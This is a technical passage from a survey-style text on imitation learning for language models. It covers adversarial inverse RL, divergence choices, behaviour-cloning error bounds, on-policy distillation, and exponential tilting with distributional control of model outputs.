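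If $f$ can be any function of the state and action, then at a perfect match it equals $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$. This is Reward A from the previous section, which may lead a policy astray when the environment changes. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) therefore splits $f$ into a reward $g$ and a potential $h$:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

When each action has a single outcome and the true reward depends only on the state, the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy is $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. This has the same form as $f$, so $g = r$ and $h = V$ is one solution. Two states are *linked* if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. If all states are linked, the solution is unique up to added constants.

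The corridor robot illustrates why this condition is enough. Any other solution would have to add shaping, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, without making $g$ depend on the action, so $\Phi$ must be the same in every square the robot could enter next. From the first square, the robot can move to the middle one or push against the wall and stay, so $\Phi$ is equal in those two squares. From the middle square, it can reach the first and the last, so $\Phi$ is the same in all three. The shaping then adds only a constant, which doesn't affect behaviour.

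Fu and colleagues also prove that a reward can give the right policy under all possible dynamics only if it depends on the state alone. A reward for pressing "right", for example, fails once someone swaps the robot's controls.

Text generation doesn't meet the condition, because two texts are linked only if they differ only in their last token, so no chain of links connects aa to ba, for example. Restricting the reward to states doesn't help, because the state is the text so far, which includes the last token, so a reward on states can express any reward on tokens.

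### Testing whether the reward transfers

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in small random environments with 16 states. With a state-only reward, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and training on that reward under new dynamics gave the best possible performance. When the reward could also depend on the action, the policy trained under the new dynamics did only slightly better than random.

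Two larger tests followed. In one, the researchers moved the opening in a maze wall from left to right after learning the reward. Only the state-only version of AIRL consistently produced policies that reached the goal. The other recovered rewards favoured the old route, now blocked. In the other test, the demonstrator was a four-legged "ant" that ran forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs.

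| Method | Score with two legs disabled |
|---|---|
| Policy copied from GAIL | −58.8 |
| Trajectory-level discriminator, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |

Under the AIRL policy, the ant turned round and crawled with its two working legs, a gait that no demonstration contained. The policy still earned only 41% of the score of a policy trained on the true reward.

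The state-only restriction also lowers performance when the environment stays the same. With 50 demonstrations of the half-cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 when the reward could depend on the action and 892 when it couldn't, compared with 1,811 for the demonstrator. The drop was smaller on the ant and the swimmer. A designer may therefore have to choose between a reward that transfers and a policy that closely matches the demonstrator.

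AIRL's reward can also degrade during training. Fu and colleagues report that methods like AIRL often learn rewards that fit only the latest policy, because the discriminator loses what it learned from earlier ones. They reduced the problem by keeping policy samples from the previous 20 rounds as negative examples for the discriminator.

### Later criticism

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that AIRL's guarantee requires deterministic dynamics, exact convergence, a state-only true reward, and linked states. If an action randomly leads to one of two states with different values, $f$ changes with the outcome, but the logarithm of the action's probability does not. The discriminator may then be unable to output 0.5 everywhere, even when the policy matches the demonstrator exactly. The lecture note recommends fixing the reward of an anchor action instead, since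 this method can identify rewards that depend on actions.

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists three common criticisms of AIRL: weak imitation, poor transfer and an unsatisfactory proof that training reaches an equilibrium. It argues that the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm explains some of the poor transfer. It proposes learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation, then training the new policy on that reward with soft actor-critic.

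In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid alternating between reward and policy updates, which they argue makes training slow and unstable. They first fit a diffusion policy to the demonstrations. This policy generates actions by gradually removing noise, and the direction in which it adjusts an action also shows the direction in which $Q(s,a)$ increases. They use this to estimate $Q$ and $V$, then calculate the reward from both.

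Their method ran two to three times as fast as the fastest alternatives on most robotics and maze tasks and recovered rewards about as well. But the adjustments determine $Q$ only up to a separate constant for each state, so the method needs an extra step to estimate those constants. The demonstrator's behaviour doesn't determine them either, because they act as the potential in potential shaping. The method also relies on continuous actions, so it doesn't apply directly to tokens.

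### When adversarial imitation needs fewer demonstrations

Researchers often explain GAIL's results by behaviour cloning's tendency to accumulate mistakes. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) instead emphasises what each method has to estimate. The number of demonstrations that behaviour cloning needs depends on how many policies it has to choose between, whereas the number for adversarial imitation depends on the range of possible rewards, because the learner can work out the policy by practising in the environment.

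Suppose we know that the corridor robot earns 1 in one of the three squares and 0 in the others. A single demonstration that ends with the robot pushing against the far wall indicates that the reward is in the last square, and the robot can then learn by practice what to do in the other squares. Behaviour cloning would need a demonstration of the action in each square. If only one reward function were possible, adversarial imitation would be ordinary reinforcement learning and would need no demonstrations. When the reward function could be almost anything, adversarial imitation loses this advantage over behaviour cloning.

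Demonstrations can also reduce the amount of practice. Ho and Ermon expected that starting GAIL from a behaviour-cloned policy would speed up learning significantly, but later experiments found little benefit, because the policy usually got worse early in adversarial training. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trace this to the initial reward, which is still random. Their bound on the gap in return between the demonstrator and the learner includes the term

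$$\frac{1}{K}\Big[\big(J_{r^*}(\pi_E) - J_{r^*}(\pi_1)\big) - \big(J_{r_1}(\pi_E) - J_{r_1}(\pi_1)\big)\Big]$$

where $K$ is the number of training rounds, $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy under the reward $r$, and $\pi_1$ and $r_1$ are the initial policy and reward. The term compares the demonstrator's true lead over the initial policy with its lead under the initial reward. Improving the policy alone doesn't correct a misleading reward.

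For example, suppose the two-token policy already matches the demonstrator, but the untrained discriminator happens to assign 1 to ba and 0 to everything else. One update with a KL penalty of weight 1 raises the share of ba from 10% to 23%.

Xu and colleagues therefore take the initial reward from the cloned policy as well, setting it to $\log \pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(a \mid s)$. The logarithm of the demonstrator's policy is a shaped version of the true reward, and shaping doesn't change the difference in return between two policies. An accurate copy of it is thus enough to make the term small, even though nobody has recovered the true reward. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the term is then at most of order

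$$\frac{C\,|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|\,H^2}{KN}$$

for $N$ demonstrations of $H$ steps in an environment with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions. $C$ is the largest factor by which the cloned policy visits any state more often than the demonstrator does. With enough demonstrations, the overall bound is better than an earlier one for adversarial imitation without pretraining.

On all eight simulated control tasks tested, pretraining both parts matched or beat the learning speed of earlier adversarial methods. Pretraining only the policy worked about as well as no pretraining and was less stable. Each result comes from three training runs. The theory covers only environments with finitely many states and actions.

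The guarantee concerns return, which can improve while the match to the demonstrator gets worse. If a two-token policy that already matches the demonstrator takes one update on the log-probability reward, with the same KL penalty as before, it produces aa 62% of the time instead of 45%. Its average return under the reward recovered in the first section rises from 1.07 to 1.27, but its distribution no longer matches the demonstrator's.

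## What counts as a match: distributions and divergences

In the last example of the previous section, an update raised a policy's return but made its responses less like the demonstrator's, so a high return doesn't show that a policy imitates well. Matching the demonstrator can mean matching its next-action probabilities, its occupancy measure, its distribution over whole trajectories, or only the averages of some chosen features. If the match is imperfect, the trained policy also depends on how we measure the difference.

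### Actions, visits, trajectories and features

Suppose the demonstrator's choices depend only on the current state. A policy with the same next-action probabilities in every state the demonstrator reaches has the same trajectory distribution. Equal trajectory distributions imply equal occupancy measures, and an occupancy measure determines the next-action probabilities in the states it covers. These three kinds of exact match are therefore equivalent, and each implies equal averages for every feature of states and actions.

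The equivalence fails if the demonstrator remembers something the state leaves out. Suppose the demonstrator meets two forks in a row, and the state records only which fork it is. The demonstrator goes left at both forks half the time and right at both forks the other half. A policy that goes left or right with equal probability at each fork has the same occupancy measure, because it also takes each turn half the time. But half of its walks combine a left turn with a right turn, which the demonstrator never does. In text generation, the state contains all the text so far, so the equivalence can fail this way only if the model doesn't use some of that text.

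Matching only state visits is weaker still. On a circular track of three squares with a random starting point, a robot that always moves clockwise visits each square as often as one that always moves anticlockwise. Matching only feature averages can leave even more undetermined. The maximum-entropy fit to the number of a's matched the demonstrator's average of 1.15 but produced ba 24% of the time instead of 10%. Such a mismatch is a fault in an imitator, but a designer who wants to change only certain properties of a model's output may prefer to match only those properties.

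Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) prove in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* that the divergence between two trajectory distributions is at least as large as the divergence between their average state-action distributions. If the trajectory distributions nearly match, the state-action distributions must too, but the reverse is not guaranteed. In the fork example, the divergence between state-action distributions is zero, while the forward KL divergence between trajectory distributions is $\log 2$, or 0.69.

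Ke and colleagues would prefer to match trajectories, but they match visits because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with length. Matching visits is enough for many purposes. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the average rewards per step under two distributions of visits differ by at most the total variation distance between them, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models* (2021) uses a bound of this kind to justify matching occupancy measures.

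### Supervised fine-tuning matches trajectories

Supervised fine-tuning scores one token at a time and never samples from the policy, yet it minimises a divergence between whole trajectories. The policy and the demonstrator face the same starting states and the same dynamics, so those factors cancel in the ratio of their trajectory probabilities:

$$\log\frac{p_E(\tau)}{p_\pi(\tau)} = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi_E(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

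Averaging over the demonstrator's trajectories gives the forward KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_E \,\|\, p_\pi) = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{p_E}\Big[\sum_t \log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]}_{\text{SFT loss}} \;-\; \underbrace{\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{p_E}\Big[\sum_t \log\pi_E(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]\Big)}_{\text{demonstrator's entropy}}$$

Training can't change the second term. In the original two-token example, the uniform policy has a loss of 1.39 and the demonstrator has an entropy of 1.24. The difference is 0.15, the forward KL divergence given in the first section.

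The reverse KL divergence averages the same sum of log-ratios, with the sign flipped, over the policy's trajectories. If the demonstrator's probabilities are unknown, a discriminator can estimate the ratios.

### Covering every mode or choosing one

If the policy can represent the demonstrator exactly, every divergence has its minimum at the same place. The choice matters when it can't.

Suppose a demonstrator answers *aa* or *bb* 49% of the time each, and *ab* or *ba* 1% of the time each. The policy's second token is chosen independently of the first, so its only parameters are the probabilities of *a* in each position. The demonstrator writes *a* half the time in each position, so minimizing forward KL sets both probabilities to 0.5, which gives each of the four responses a probability of 25%. The policy then answers *ab* or *ba* half the time, while the demonstrator does so only 2% of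 the time.

Reverse KL penalises those responses heavily. The even spread has a reverse KL divergence of 1.27, while a policy that always answers aa has a divergence of 0.71. The best policy under reverse KL writes a about 97.6% of the time in each position, which makes aa 95% of its responses and lowers the divergence to 0.67. Its mirror image, which favours bb, is equally good, so which of the two policies training reaches depends on where it starts.

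A peak in the demonstrator's distribution is a *mode*. Researchers therefore call forward KL *mode-covering* and reverse KL *mode-seeking*.

Both belong to the family of *f-divergences*, which have the form

$$D_f(P, Q) = \sum_y Q(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right)$$

for a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$. With the demonstrator as $P$ and the policy as $Q$, $f(u) = u\log u$ gives forward KL and $f(u) = -\log u$ gives reverse KL. The table compares four members of the family in this example.

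| Divergence | Even spread | Always aa | Best policy of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.60 | infinite | 25% for each response |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.18 | 0.22 | 25% for each response |
| Total variation | 0.48 | 0.51 | aa 49%, ab 21%, ba 21%, bb 9%, or its mirror image |
| Reverse KL | 1.27 | 0.71 | aa 95%, or bb 95% |

Ke and colleagues argue that covering the modes can be dangerous. If a demonstrator steers left or right around a tree and the policy can represent only one steering angle with some noise, minimizing forward KL produces a policy that drives into the tree. They listed every policy in two small problems and found that minimizing reverse KL gave a policy that matched one of the demonstrator's modes, while minimizing forward KL or Jensen–Shannon, the divergence behind GAIL, gave policies that fell between them. Their larger tests, on simulated robots, provide little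 evidence on this question because the demonstrators had only one mode and training became reliable only after the researchers added some of the true reward to the objective.

A driver can pass the tree on either side, but a policy that almost never answers bb fails if the goal is to produce text as varied as the examples.

The methods in the previous section also differ in what they match. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) shows that adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) minimises reverse KL between occupancy measures, while behaviour cloning minimises forward KL between actions in the demonstrator's states. AIRL's advantage over behaviour cloning could therefore come from the direction of the divergence or from matching states as well as actions. To separate these explanations, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu changed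 AIRL's reward to minimise forward KL between occupancy measures, and called the resulting method FAIRL. The table gives average scores with four demonstrations.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | AIRL (reverse KL) | FAIRL (forward KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | −62 | 8,043 | 7,924 |
| Ant | 82 | 6,024 | 6,607 |
| Walker | 1,804 | 3,979 | 4,297 |
| Hopper | 1,435 | 3,393 | 3,379 |

Reversing the direction of the divergence made little difference, so Ghasemipour and colleagues attribute most of the gain over behaviour cloning to matching states. But both adversarial methods also trained by acting in the simulator, which behaviour cloning did not, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from that alone. It also doesn't show which direction is better when the demonstrators' behaviour has several modes.

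The same researchers also trained policies without demonstrations. They specified a distribution over positions by hand, such as a wave drawn in space, and a simulated arm learned to trace it. The target distribution therefore doesn't have to come from a demonstrator.

### Compounding errors

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved the quadratic bound, mentioned in the first section, on a cloned policy's mistakes. Suppose the policy chooses a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the demonstrator's states, and each step costs at most 1. Over $T$ steps, the policy's expected cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most $T^2\epsilon$. The bound grows with $T^2$ because the policy has $T$ chances to make a first mistake, and each can lead to unfamiliar states where it goes wrong for the rest of the trajectory.

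For example, suppose the demonstrator writes only a's, and the policy has learned to repeat the previous token, which it does 99% of the time. It makes one mistake per 100 tokens on the demonstrator's text, but when it writes its own text, a stray b starts a run of b's that lasts until the next slip. A formula for errors of this kind in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an average of about 0.5 wrong tokens in a text of 10 and about 29 in a text of 100.

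Their remedy is *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything and return to step 2.

If the policy's error rate is $\epsilon$ in the states it reaches itself, the bound on the extra cost falls to $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. In the example, the demonstrator would follow a stray b with an a, so $u$ is 1 and a 1% error rate means one wrong token per 100. The policy could not have learned this recovery from the original demonstrations, because they contained no b. If nobody can repair a mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic in $T$ again.

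These bounds take the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead ask how good a policy $n$ demonstrations can produce. They study behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the one that language models use, and measure the mismatch by the squared Hellinger distance, $D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_\tau \big(\sqrt{P(\tau)} - \sqrt{Q(\tau)}\big)^2$. If the set $\Pi$ of policies that the learner considers contains the demonstrator's, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

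$$D_H^2(p_\pi, p_E) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

For a deterministic demonstrator, the shortfall in return is at most $4R\,D_H^2$, where $R$ is the largest possible return. Neither bound depends explicitly on trajectory length. With 1,000 candidate policies and 10,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is under 1% of $R$ with 95% confidence, whether a response has 10 tokens or 10,000.

In the proof, a trajectory is wrong if it contains any deviation. Until the first deviation, the policy and the demonstrator pass through the same states, so the chance of deviating is the same whether it is measured on the policy's trajectories or the demonstrator's. Longer demonstrations provide more evidence against a policy that slips. After ten demonstrations of 100 tokens each, a policy that always writes "a" has a likelihood about 23,000 times that of the policy that slips 1% of the time, so training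 would rule out the policy that slips.

The result requires that the return stay within a fixed range as responses get longer and that the set of candidate policies not grow with length. The second condition usually requires the policy to use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do. For a demonstrator who acts at random, the bound on the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. But Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, no on-policy method can improve on these guarantees.

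Experiments by Foster and colleagues partly support this. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer trajectories did not make cloning noticeably worse. But when a small transformer learned to close sequences of brackets, it fell further short of the demonstrator as the sequences got longer. The researchers attribute this to the task, because longer sequences required a more complex network to represent the demonstrator.

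### What remains of the case for on-policy training

The assumption most likely to fail for language models is that the learner can represent the demonstrator. A small model usually can't represent a large one, and no model fully represents the people who wrote its training text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that when this assumption fails, errors can again grow with length $T$. Even with a well-behaved set of candidate policies, next-token training can produce a policy whose squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator is about $T$ times that of the best policy available, and in the worst case the ratio has no limit.

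A modified loss can keep the ratio close to $T$. Rohatgi and colleagues show that no objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can get it much lower, even when training on the policy's own states. A min-max method that compares whole trajectories avoids this limit in theory but is impractical to compute. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can do much better than $T$, even for a simple class of models.

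The case for on-policy training therefore depends on the task. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which the demonstrator draws its first move from a complicated distribution, but an easy second move corrects any bad first move. A learner that has only demonstrations must learn that distribution. If it can also ask how to recover from its own mistakes, it only has to learn the second move, which takes a few episodes however complicated the distribution is.

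Imperfect optimisation is another reason. Beltran-Velez and colleagues prove that an image generator can have an arbitrarily small training loss and still produce poor images, because early errors take it to inputs it never saw in training. They also trained one generator by reinforcement learning and a second on the first's images, and the second never reached the first's reward. These results are for image models trained with a different loss, so they support the argument for text only by analogy.

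### On-policy distillation

DAgger asks the demonstrator for one action in each state. If the demonstrator is another language model, the *teacher*, it can supply the probability of every possible next token. *On-policy distillation* uses these probabilities to train a *student*:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes the same response and gives its next-token probabilities at each position.
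3. The update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at those positions, usually by lowering the reverse KL divergence.

*Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that this amounts to reinforcement learning in which each sampled token has the reward

$$\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi$ the student. Suppose the teacher is the original two-token demonstrator and the student, which starts out uniform, writes ba. The rewards are $\log(0.4/0.5) = -0.22$ for b and $\log(0.25/0.5) = -0.69$ for a. They add up to −0.92, which is the score that the best discriminator gave ba against the uniform policy in the previous section. The training loop doesn't need a discriminator to estimate this number, and it doesn't infer any lasting reward. An automatic check of the finished response would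 give both tokens the same credit, but here each token has its own.

The sum of the token-level divergences, averaged over the student's responses, equals the reverse KL divergence between whole responses, but the usual update does not fully minimise it. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) holds the student's latest responses fixed in its loss, so the update ignores how an early token affects the match at later positions. In the 49% example, half of the teacher's responses start with a, so the update pulls the student towards 50% at the first position. The second position then also settles at 50%, and the student gives every response a probability of 25%. To reach the policy that mostly answers aa, the update would have to credit the first token for the better match it makes possible at the second.

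*Learning What to Imitate* (2026) explains that the direction of the divergence and the source of the text are separate choices. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a report on a model for engineering tasks, uses forward KL on the student's own text. This is closer to DAgger than to supervised fine-tuning because the teacher corrects the student in states the student reaches.

Implementations also differ in how many tokens they compare at each position. Using only the sampled token takes little compute but gives a noisy estimate of the divergence. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) compares the student's 16 most likely tokens and drops the rest. *Micius-Flash* compares the teacher's top 32 and adds one category for all remaining probability. Distillation needs other methods when only the teacher's text is available, without its probabilities.

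### Results and use in recent models

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports reproducing an earlier result from the Qwen3 models, in which distillation matched reinforcement learning on reasoning tests with a fraction of the computing power. According to McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, the student scored 70% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, using about a tenth of the computing power of reinforcement learning. This comparison favours distillation if it leaves out the computing power used to train the teacher.

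In 2026, developers began to use the method to combine several specialised models into one. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) proposed *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*. Developers first fine-tune a general model, then train a separate specialist for each field, mostly by reinforcement learning. A single student model then responds to prompts from every field, and the specialist in each prompt's field grades the responses. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, lists DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those that use this approach.

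*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a unified model that learns from specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks by minimising reverse KL. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds that DeepSeek used more than ten teachers and compared distributions over the full vocabulary at each position. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists with reverse KL as the only training objective. The specialists' own training used rewards, but the final stage only matches the unified model's distribution to theirs.

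Sending each prompt to a single teacher avoids having to average the teachers' distributions. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that when several teachers grade the same prompt, the best student under reverse KL is a normalised geometric mean of their distributions. That student never gives a response that one teacher would never give, even if every other teacher favours it.

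The student can also learn habits without being rewarded for them. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes an experiment in which a student learned to reason more briefly from a teacher that did so, with no task reward and no loss of performance.

A skilled teacher does not guarantee success. *MOPD* (2026) reports that the merged MiMo-V2-Flash model matched or exceeded its specialists on most benchmarks. A smaller experiment replaced the mathematics specialist, which came from the same starting model as the student, with a stronger model from a different one. When training used only the sampled tokens, scores on two of the five benchmarks fell from 51 to 46 and from 65 to 52. When training compared the most likely tokens instead, both scores fell below 1, and training collapsed after about 18 steps. One possible reason is that the student's text was too unlike the new teacher's for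 the teacher's probabilities to be useful.

Reverse KL can also reduce variety. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) adds forward KL at positions where the teacher is uncertain, so the student keeps several plausible continuations. On six mathematics benchmarks, this raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 1.4 percentage points for a student with 0.6 billion parameters and 5.1 points for one with 4 billion.

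Training a student only to match its teacher does not reward it for surpassing the teacher. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes how MiMo-V2.5 addresses this by combining the distillation signal with a weighted reward for the outcome of each response. The target then becomes the teacher's distribution shifted towards successful responses.

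## Changing a model's output distribution to meet chosen targets

In the last example of the previous section, the target was the teacher's distribution shifted towards successful responses. A designer can make a similar shift without a teacher or demonstrator. Suppose a model's text is mostly fine, but it hedges too rarely. The designer wants it to hedge more often without changing anything else.

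### The smallest change that meets a target

Let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the original model, and let the feature $\phi(y)$ be 1 if the response $y$ hedges and 0 if it doesn't. Many distributions hedge 30% of the time, including one that uses the same hedged answer every time. To stay close to the original model, we can choose the one with the lowest KL divergence from it:

$$\min_p \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_y p(y)\,\phi(y) = \mu, \quad \sum_y p(y) = 1$$

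The maximum-entropy derivation carries over, with $\log p(y)$ replaced by $\log\left(p(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right)$. With multipliers $\lambda$ for the feature and $\nu$ for the total probability, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - 1 + \lambda\cdot\phi(y) + \nu = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda\cdot\phi(y)}}{Z(\lambda)}$$

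This operation is called *exponential tilting*. If $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is uniform, the result is the maximum-entropy distribution.

Suppose the model hedges in 10% of its answers and the designer wants 30%. Tilting multiplies the odds of hedging by $e^\lambda$, so

$$\lambda = \log\frac{0.3/0.7}{0.1/0.9} = 1.35, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\lambda \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = 0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.1} + 0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.9} = 0.15$$

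The new distribution's KL divergence from the original is 0.15 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). Every hedged answer becomes three times as likely and every other answer 0.78 times as likely, so answers within each group keep their relative probabilities.

A model could also reach 30% by giving the same answer every time it hedges. If that answer originally had a probability of 1%, the new distribution's divergence from the original model would be 0.84 nats. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, use a theorem that explains the difference. For any distribution that meets the target, the divergence from the original model equals the tilted distribution's divergence from the original (0.15 nats) plus the chosen distribution's divergence from the tilted one (0.69 nats here).

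We can find the weight using only samples from the original model. Among 1,000 answers, about 100 hedge. If we count each of those $e^{1.35} = 3.86$ times, they make up 386 of a weighted total of 1,286, or 30%. This also works for several features at once, but it becomes unreliable when few samples have the desired property.

The weight of 1.35 applies when the original model hedges equally often on every prompt. Suppose instead that it hedges on 1% of easy questions and 19% of hard ones, and that the two types are equally common. The smallest change that raises the average to 30% uses a weight of 1.65 for both types. The model then hedges on 5% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones, and its average KL divergence from the original model is 0.18 nats. Requiring 30% on each type would increase the divergence to 0.41 nats and make the model hedge as often on easy questions as on hard ones.

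### A reward that explains nobody's preferences

The term $\lambda\cdot\phi(y)$ acts as a reward. In the one-prompt example, the tilted distribution is the optimum for reinforcement learning with a reward of 1.35 for hedging, $\beta = 1$ and the original model as reference. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning would infer the same reward from a demonstrator who hedged 30% of the time, if it used the original model as its base distribution.

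Here, though, the designer chose the 30%, and the weight only measures how far that is from 10%. If the next version of the model hedges 20% of the time, training it on the old reward would raise this to 49%. Reaching the 30% target would now require a weight of only 0.54, so the designer can keep the target but must recompute the reward.

### Reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty

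The first section noted that KL-penalised reinforcement learning also aims at a tilted distribution, $\pi^*$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, make this the basis of a different account of what such training does. Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

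Training can't change $\beta\log Z$, so maximising the left side means minimising the divergence from $\pi^*$. In Bayesian terms, the reference policy is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence and $\pi^*$ is the posterior.

Without the penalty, if hedging earns 1 and anything else earns 0, every policy that always hedges is optimal, including one that always gives the same hedged answer. If a single response has the highest reward, the only optimal policy always gives that response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this *distribution collapse*. A more accurate reward or better exploration doesn't prevent it, because the collapsed policy maximizes the objective.

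With the penalty, the same reward gives 30% hedging if $\beta$ is 0.74 and 99.96% if $\beta$ is 0.1. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) object that the penalty leaves the target distribution implicit and gives $\beta$ no clear meaning. They also argue that a reward for individual texts can't express a target such as 50% hedging. This is true without a penalty, because any positive reward for hedging leads to 100% and any negative reward leads to 0%. With a penalty, some reward does produce the target, but someone has to calculate it from the target first.

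How much of the original distribution to keep depends on the model's purpose. In an online discussion, Korbak described the choice as between a decision-maker acting in the world and a model of a probability distribution over texts. A decision-maker may need only the best action. Korbak suggested that for a conversational model, web text may already roughly reflect human preferences, so a reward would only have to adjust the distribution learned from it. Another participant considered staying close to the original distribution a hack, and preferred to capture what people care about more accurately and then optimise that.

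The penalty may also matter less in practice than in theory. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that, at the same KL divergence, training with an explicit penalty produces more of the measured reward than stopping training early, but no more of the true reward. Later experiments with discriminators show that staying close to the reference model does not guarantee human-like text either.

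*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence for whole agent trajectories. The equivalence is exact only if the policy controls everything in the trajectory. When chance also affects the trajectory, as with search results, tilting whole trajectories reintroduces the error from the gambling example, which Korbak calls an optimism bias.

### Distributional control

Khalifa and colleagues turned exponential tilting into a training method, *generation with distributional control*. A designer can require a property in every text, such as being about sport, or in a fraction of texts, such as mentioning a woman in half of them. The method has two steps:

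1. Sample from the original model and find the weights that meet the targets, as in the hedging example. This defines the tilted distribution but doesn't provide a way to sample from it.
2. Train a new model to approximate it by minimising the forward KL divergence. Since nobody can sample from the target directly, the algorithm samples from a stand-in model and weights each text by how much more likely the target makes it. When the model in training comes closer to the target than the stand-in, it becomes the new stand-in.

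They tested the method on GPT-2, after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women.

| Experiment | Property | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target | Woman | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| Four targets at once | Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| | Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |
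| Scientists, half of them women | Science | 1.2% | 100% | 74.7% |
| | Woman | 7.4% | 50% | 28.8% |

All the properties moved toward their targets, but those that had to rise fell well short. Some of the gap may come from the weights, because the search for them stopped once the squared error was below 0.01, which allows an error of up to ten percentage points. The rest comes from the second step, which Khalifa and colleagues consider the hard part.

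In 17 other experiments, every text had to have a given property, so ordinary reinforcement learning could serve as a comparison. Without a KL penalty, it met the requirement quickly but produced repetitive text. Even with the penalty, in the experiment on very positive text, it wrote the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism 4,418 times in 10,000 samples. Every text that passed received the same reward, so the exact optimum with the penalty would have kept the original model's proportions among those texts. The repetition therefore probably came from the training process. Distributional control produced more varied text but met the requirement slightly less often.

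*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) extended the second step to any f-divergence. Each sampled text gets a score that depends on the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the policy. For forward KL, the score is the ratio itself. For reverse KL, it is the logarithm of the ratio, up to a constant. If the target makes a text 100 times as likely as the policy does, the score is 100 under forward KL and 4.6 under reverse KL, so a single rare text can dominate a forward KL update. Subtracting the average score reduces this noise, and Korbak and colleagues found that it made training more stable, particularly with small batches.

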